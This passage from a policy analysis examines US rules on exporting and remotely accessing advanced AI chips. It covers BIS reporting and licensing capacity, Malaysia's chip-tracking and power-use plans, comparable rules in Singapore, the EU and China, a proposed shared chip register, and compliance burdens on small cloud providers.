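The reports also cover the buyers BIS worries about least, because a supplier files one only if it uses the exclusion for recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. BIS will get a monthly account of the chips Microsoft receives in Malaysia, while a locally owned cloud company has to apply for a licence. This division is sensible because BIS can ask questions before it grants a licence, but the rule doesn't include the local company's deliveries in the monthly reports after BIS approves one.

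Reading the reports should be manageable. If 200 suppliers each filed one a month and an analyst spent an hour on each, the reading would take 2,400 hours a year, a little more than one person's work. But inspecting one delivery from each report would take 2,400 inspections a year, more than BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025.

The reports could be harder to add up than to read, because the same chips may be reported more than once. Morrison Foerster points out that the reporting duty applies to reexporters and companies making transfers within a country as well as to exporters. A server maker in Taiwan might report 1,000 chips shipped to a Malaysian distributor for an American cloud company, and the distributor might report the same 1,000 when it delivers them. Without serial numbers, an analyst could easily count 2,000. Names, product codes and dates would help match the entries, but less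 so if the distributor combined shipments or split one up.

The licence applications will take more staff time. BIS handled about 30,500 applications for all products in 2025 and took 62 days on average, two more than in 2024. At that pace, a data centre that already serves large Chinese customers would have to apply by 17 December 2026 to get an answer by the 17 February 2027 deadline, and an application about Tencent would probably take longer. BIS could prevent much of the disruption by letting existing service continue while an application is pending.

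### From a lead to a decision

BIS has sometimes had the information and not acted on it. A former Commerce official told CBS News that the department's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had been delivered, but that its directors took no action. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* also quotes a former employee who said that additions to the Entity List had come to "a complete stop". All four former officials interviewed by CBS News were anonymous, but the Federal Register supports the claim about the Entity List. BIS added no one to the list between 9 October 2025 and 23 November 2026, when it added Megaspeed. A BIS official had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site 26 months earlier.

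Hiring 290 agents would not fix this if the reason was diplomatic, as it reportedly was for the more than 100 listings that the US government held back. An analyst can spot a suspicious buyer in a monthly report, but the people who decide whether to cut the buyer off are also negotiating over tariffs and rare earths.

Loss of expertise may also be part of the explanation. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including specialists in semiconductors and enforcement. Congress could require BIS to decide on a credible lead within a fixed time or explain the delay to its oversight committees. The committees would then learn whether decisions were delayed by a lack of staff or by the need for political approval. On 20 November, Commerce's inspector general opened an evaluation of the bureau's oversight of advanced chips, which may show what caused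 the delays in past cases.

### Malaysia asks Washington for the list

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The permits create a record when someone declares that chips are leaving, but they don't record who brought the chips in. A smuggler who labels a server as something else won't apply for a permit.

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of importers so that officials could enter them in a registry and watch for chips being sent elsewhere. Malaysian customs must already receive some kind of declaration for these shipments, but the importer on the form may be a logistics firm, and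 ordinary customs codes for servers don't distinguish a machine with eight B200s from one that runs a company's email.

Johari's first response to the Megaspeed affair shows what officials can do without such records. On 12 November he said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. bdnews24 (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. Within a week he described an investigation that would check with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini) reports that he said he had seen no documents proving re-export and wanted to see the shipping manifests. A manifest would be good evidence against a careless exporter, but one is much less likely to exist for chips that left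 in mislabelled crates.

He also complained that Washington had sent nothing official about its new rule, so he knew only what the media had reported. He still told operators to comply with it or leave. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia planned to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects once it received them.

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with a lower status under US export controls. The new licence applications and monthly reports should together give BIS most of the list Johari wants, at least for new shipments, and it would be odd to punish Malaysia for not monitoring buyers whose names BIS already has. US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, but it lets the Commerce Secretary release it in the national interest.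 Sharing the names with Malaysia seems a good use of that power, with limits on how Malaysia may use them. For older shipments, Nvidia and the server makers have the best records.

### Counting chips by the electricity bill

Malaysia would collect some of this information domestically under a planned law on chip imports and electricity use. Data center operators would also have to disclose where their sites are, who runs them and who their very large customers are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Comparing the import and power figures is meant to reveal sites that have imported chips but aren't running them.

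The calculation is simple:

number of chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead × load)

Here "power per chip" includes a share of the rest of the server. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server at up to about 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 with B200s, or about 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip. "Overhead" is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, and covers cooling and losses. "Load" is the average share of its maximum power that each server draws. For a site drawing 10 megawatts, reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

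| Chip | Overhead | Load | Chips at the site | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.5 | 100% | 5,200 | 83 million |
| H100 | 1.2 | 60% | 10,900 | 172 million |
| B200 | 1.5 | 100% | 3,700 | 134 million |
| B200 | 1.2 | 60% | 7,800 | 280 million |

The highest count is nearly three times the lowest. Megaspeed's sites appeared to be missing about 37 percent of the chips it had imported, and this range is wide enough that it could account for even a gap that large. Tom's Hardware adds that companies may import chips long before they switch them on, so low electricity use can have an innocent cause. A dishonest operator could also hide missing chips by running ordinary servers to use the power those chips would have drawn.

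Officials could do much better if they knew the chip model and the site's overhead. If an operator had declared 10,000 B200s and the whole site drew 2 megawatts, most of the chips could not be working, since they would need nearly 18 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling, and an inspector should visit the site. The method is much less useful against an operator who has sold 500 of the 10,000 chips, because a 5 percent drop in power could also come from a week of lighter use.

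Malaysia has not said whether operators would have to disclose the models and serial numbers of their chips, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Officials would learn more from either than from a precise electricity reading. The government also wants operators to pay for all the capacity they reserve, even if they use only half of it. This would make it expensive to rent a large data hall as cover for chips going to China, but an honest company waiting for its chips to arrive would pay the same charge.

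### Singapore, the European Union and China

Singapore's ministers said in early 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would enforce multilateral ones and would not tolerate businesses using Singapore to deceive. That February, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of making false statements to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

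American rules increasingly require buyers to make statements, and a buyer who makes a false one may be open to a fraud charge. If a Singapore data centre gives its dealer a customer list that leaves out a company in Beijing, Singapore may be able to prosecute the data centre for fraud without enforcing US export law. Singapore has weaker grounds to prosecute if the data centre tells the truth, because fraud requires a false statement. Renting computing to a Chinese company is generally legal in Singapore, so Singapore might well regard a missing American licence as a matter for BIS.

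The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations or the developer learns that it will. About 3,250 H100 chips could reach that number in 90 days at 40 percent of full speed. Because the developer has to count its own operations, the duty applies equally whether it owns the chips, rents them or splits the job among five providers. The rule can therefore cover training runs for which no single cloud provider has the full count.

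The Commission gets its information from the developer, which has the most to hide, and may get none about a developer that never offers its model in the EU. A report from the cloud provider would help check the developer's figure, but the AI Act doesn't require one. A separate EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. That threshold is low, enough power for about 400 H100s, but the reports are about efficiency and don't identify customers or chips.

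China's rules focus on services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The rules don't cover developers that use a model only internally, and they set no training-compute threshold like the EU's. China also makes network companies verify their users' identities, so its authorities can probably find out who rents computing inside the country.

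Chinese authorities have little reason to tell Washington who owns a Chinese customer, and Chinese law makes it difficult for companies to do so themselves. The Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese customer could probably still show its ownership papers to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, because the data centre is a private business. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked the customer for the papers directly, Chinese authorities could refuse to approve their release.

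BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that the United States and its partners don't apply the same controls in some areas, particularly on equipment for making chips. A supplier in one country can therefore be legally required to report a sale that a competitor in another country could make without reporting it.

### A shared register

If governments kept a shared list, Malaysia would not have to ask for one. Several researchers, including Heim, proposed a register of AI chips in 2024, and Shavit's plan for inspecting training runs also depends on knowing who owns each chip. Each entry would need little more than the serial number, model, current owner, the owner's ultimate parent and the site, so a register of several million chips would fit on a laptop.

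Suppose Nvidia recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 chips sold to a company in Johor, and Malaysian inspectors confirmed 940 of them. Officials would know which 60 chips to ask about. If one of the 60 later turned up in Shanghai, the register would show its last declared owner. The cheapest way to improve the remote-access rule would be to add serial numbers, which server makers already record, to the monthly reports.

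Keeping the register current would cost more than creating it. Owners would have to report resales, failed chips and moves between sites, and someone would have to check a sample of the reports. The register would also be a target for foreign intelligence services, which could use it to find out where their rivals' computing power is, and for competitors, who could learn a company's plans from its chip purchases.

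Governments could limit the damage by keeping separate registers and comparing only particular entries. Malaysia and the United States could match serial numbers by private set intersection, the technique that Heim and Egan suggested for cloud providers. This works less well for finding missing chips, which are on only one list, and the two governments would still have to agree to disclose the mismatches. China would probably stay out, so the registers could show that a chip had disappeared from Malaysia but not where it was.

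### The burden on small providers

Under the November rule, companies may need to know about their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Holland & Knight call the compliance burden significant for companies across the supply chain. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to stress the difficulty, but old contracts are a real problem. For example, an operator that signed a five-year contract in 2025 may have no right to make its customer identify its own customers.

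Much of the expense is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small neocloud's revenue. A provider with 1,000 H100s that earn $2 an hour each would take in $17.5 million a year if it rented out every chip all year. If checking customers cost $500,000 a year, that would be nearly 3 percent of its revenue. A provider with 100,000 H100s rented on the same terms could spend four times as much on checks, and that would be about 0.1 percent of its revenue.

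High thresholds are the usual way to spare small providers. Egan and Heim's would have exempted nearly all of them, whereas WilmerHale calls the remote-access rule's threshold notably low. Still, a data centre with 700 H100s that is not linked to others cannot exceed 12 million TPP, whoever its customers are, so BIS could tell dealers that they need not collect a full customer list from such a site. Dealers would still have to ask whether one Chinese company used more than half of it, because the 2023 control, as BIS reads it, has no minimum size. Most small providers could answer that one question in an afternoon.

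A safe harbour would help firms above the threshold. BIS would publish a list of checks, and a provider that completed them honestly would not be liable if a customer deceived it. BIS now assumes the worst about a dealer whose questions go unanswered, but gives no firm assurance that asking them all will protect the dealer from liability. But a published list would also show front companies which documents to prepare. BIS could reduce that risk by including sources the customer doesn't control, such as the corporate filings that linked Speedmatrix to Alibaba's subsidiary.

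Small firms also need to be able to ask BIS what the rules mean. A neocloud with 20 employees may benefit more from an adviser at BIS who answers its calls than from a higher threshold, because it is less able than a large company to pay lawyers to interpret terms like "linked data centers". BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. But according to Mondaq's account, the 2027 request doesn't mention better guidance or the licensing backlog, and Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had become less engaged with the public since the start of 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) makes a similar observation about BIS's dealings with industry.

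### Confidential customers

Most Malaysian operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, so The Straits Times reports that the analyst Royce Tan thinks the authorities should first set up a secure, confidential way for operators to report. The authorities could then identify affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information. This would work better than having operators send customer lists to chip dealers, because a dealer may also supply an operator's competitors.

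The government would still hold a list of customers, which can reveal that a drug company is training a model or that a bank is preparing to change suppliers. If the list names owners and directors, it contains personal data, and a European operator would need a legal basis for sending those details to an American dealer. Governments could reduce the risk by collecting only the ultimate parent, country and amount of computing, and asking for the rest when something looked wrong. Officials could still add up a company's rentals across providers without holding anyone's home address.

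Confidential reporting does little for customers who fear the government itself. A Malaysian company may trust its own trade ministry but object when the ministry passes the company's name to Washington. Johari has said that Malaysia would give US authorities information about sites with particular chips if they requested it. Cooperation would be easier to defend if an agreement limited those requests to export control and required that customers be told when it had been used.

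### Lawful customers turned away

A provider that finds the rules confusing may refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, even though the remote-access rule doesn't require this. A Chinese-owned design studio in Bangkok that wants 40 H100s would use about 633,000 TPP, 5 percent of the threshold. But the provider would have to investigate the studio's owners and count the chips towards the site's total for a customer paying perhaps $700,000 a year, so it would be safer and cheaper to refuse.

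Banks have often done this under money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of lawful customers who were expensive to check. The November rule is too new for good figures on cloud customers, but there is already a clear case among chip designers. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The United States is not trying to keep these chips from Israel, but the rule affects Israeli designers because BIS based its list of trusted countries on existing groups in the EAR.

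Johari expects a milder version of the same problem in Malaysia. He said US authorities could verify buyers whose final customers were American companies, while others might face more extensive checks. A Malaysian start-up with Malaysian customers could therefore wait longer for its chips than Microsoft does.

It would help customers who are refused service to have a right to know why and to appeal to someone outside the provider's sales department. BIS could also issue advance rulings on particular customers that any provider could rely on. Ten providers would then not have to investigate the same customer separately, but the rulings would add to BIS's workload, which is already more than it can handle. For customers far below the threshold, a clear statement that providers may serve them after a basic identity check would probably help more.

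### Orders for Chinese chips

The chip industry says that losing foreign customers would eventually weaken American technology. Its trade association, SIA (2024), told BIS in comments on an earlier set of chip controls that more than 80 percent of US semiconductor sales are overseas. Those sales help to pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. This is a serious argument against refusing sales but a weaker one against reporting them, because a buyer who fills in a form and gets its chips has not been lost to a competitor such as Huawei. The 80 percent figure also includes chips for phones and cars, which none of these rules affect.

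Malaysia gives some idea of how buyers might react. Data centres accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 percent, of the investment it approved between January and September 2026. Those approvals came before the November rule, so they don't reflect its effect. Royce Tan expected delays to some projects but no fundamental change in demand.

Malaysia's own disclosure law could make buyers slightly more likely to choose Chinese chips, since it would exempt them. If the law covered every AI accelerator above a given performance level, the paperwork would be the same for either supplier's chips, and Malaysia could better estimate how much electricity its data centres will need.

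Even if Chinese suppliers had more chips to export, buyers with software written for Nvidia would have to spend months adapting it. They are unlikely to switch because of a few weeks' delay for a licence, but they might if BIS refuses the licence or takes a year to answer. The number of orders lost will therefore depend more on how quickly BIS decides than on what it asks for. The first test will come in February 2027, when existing providers need their licences.
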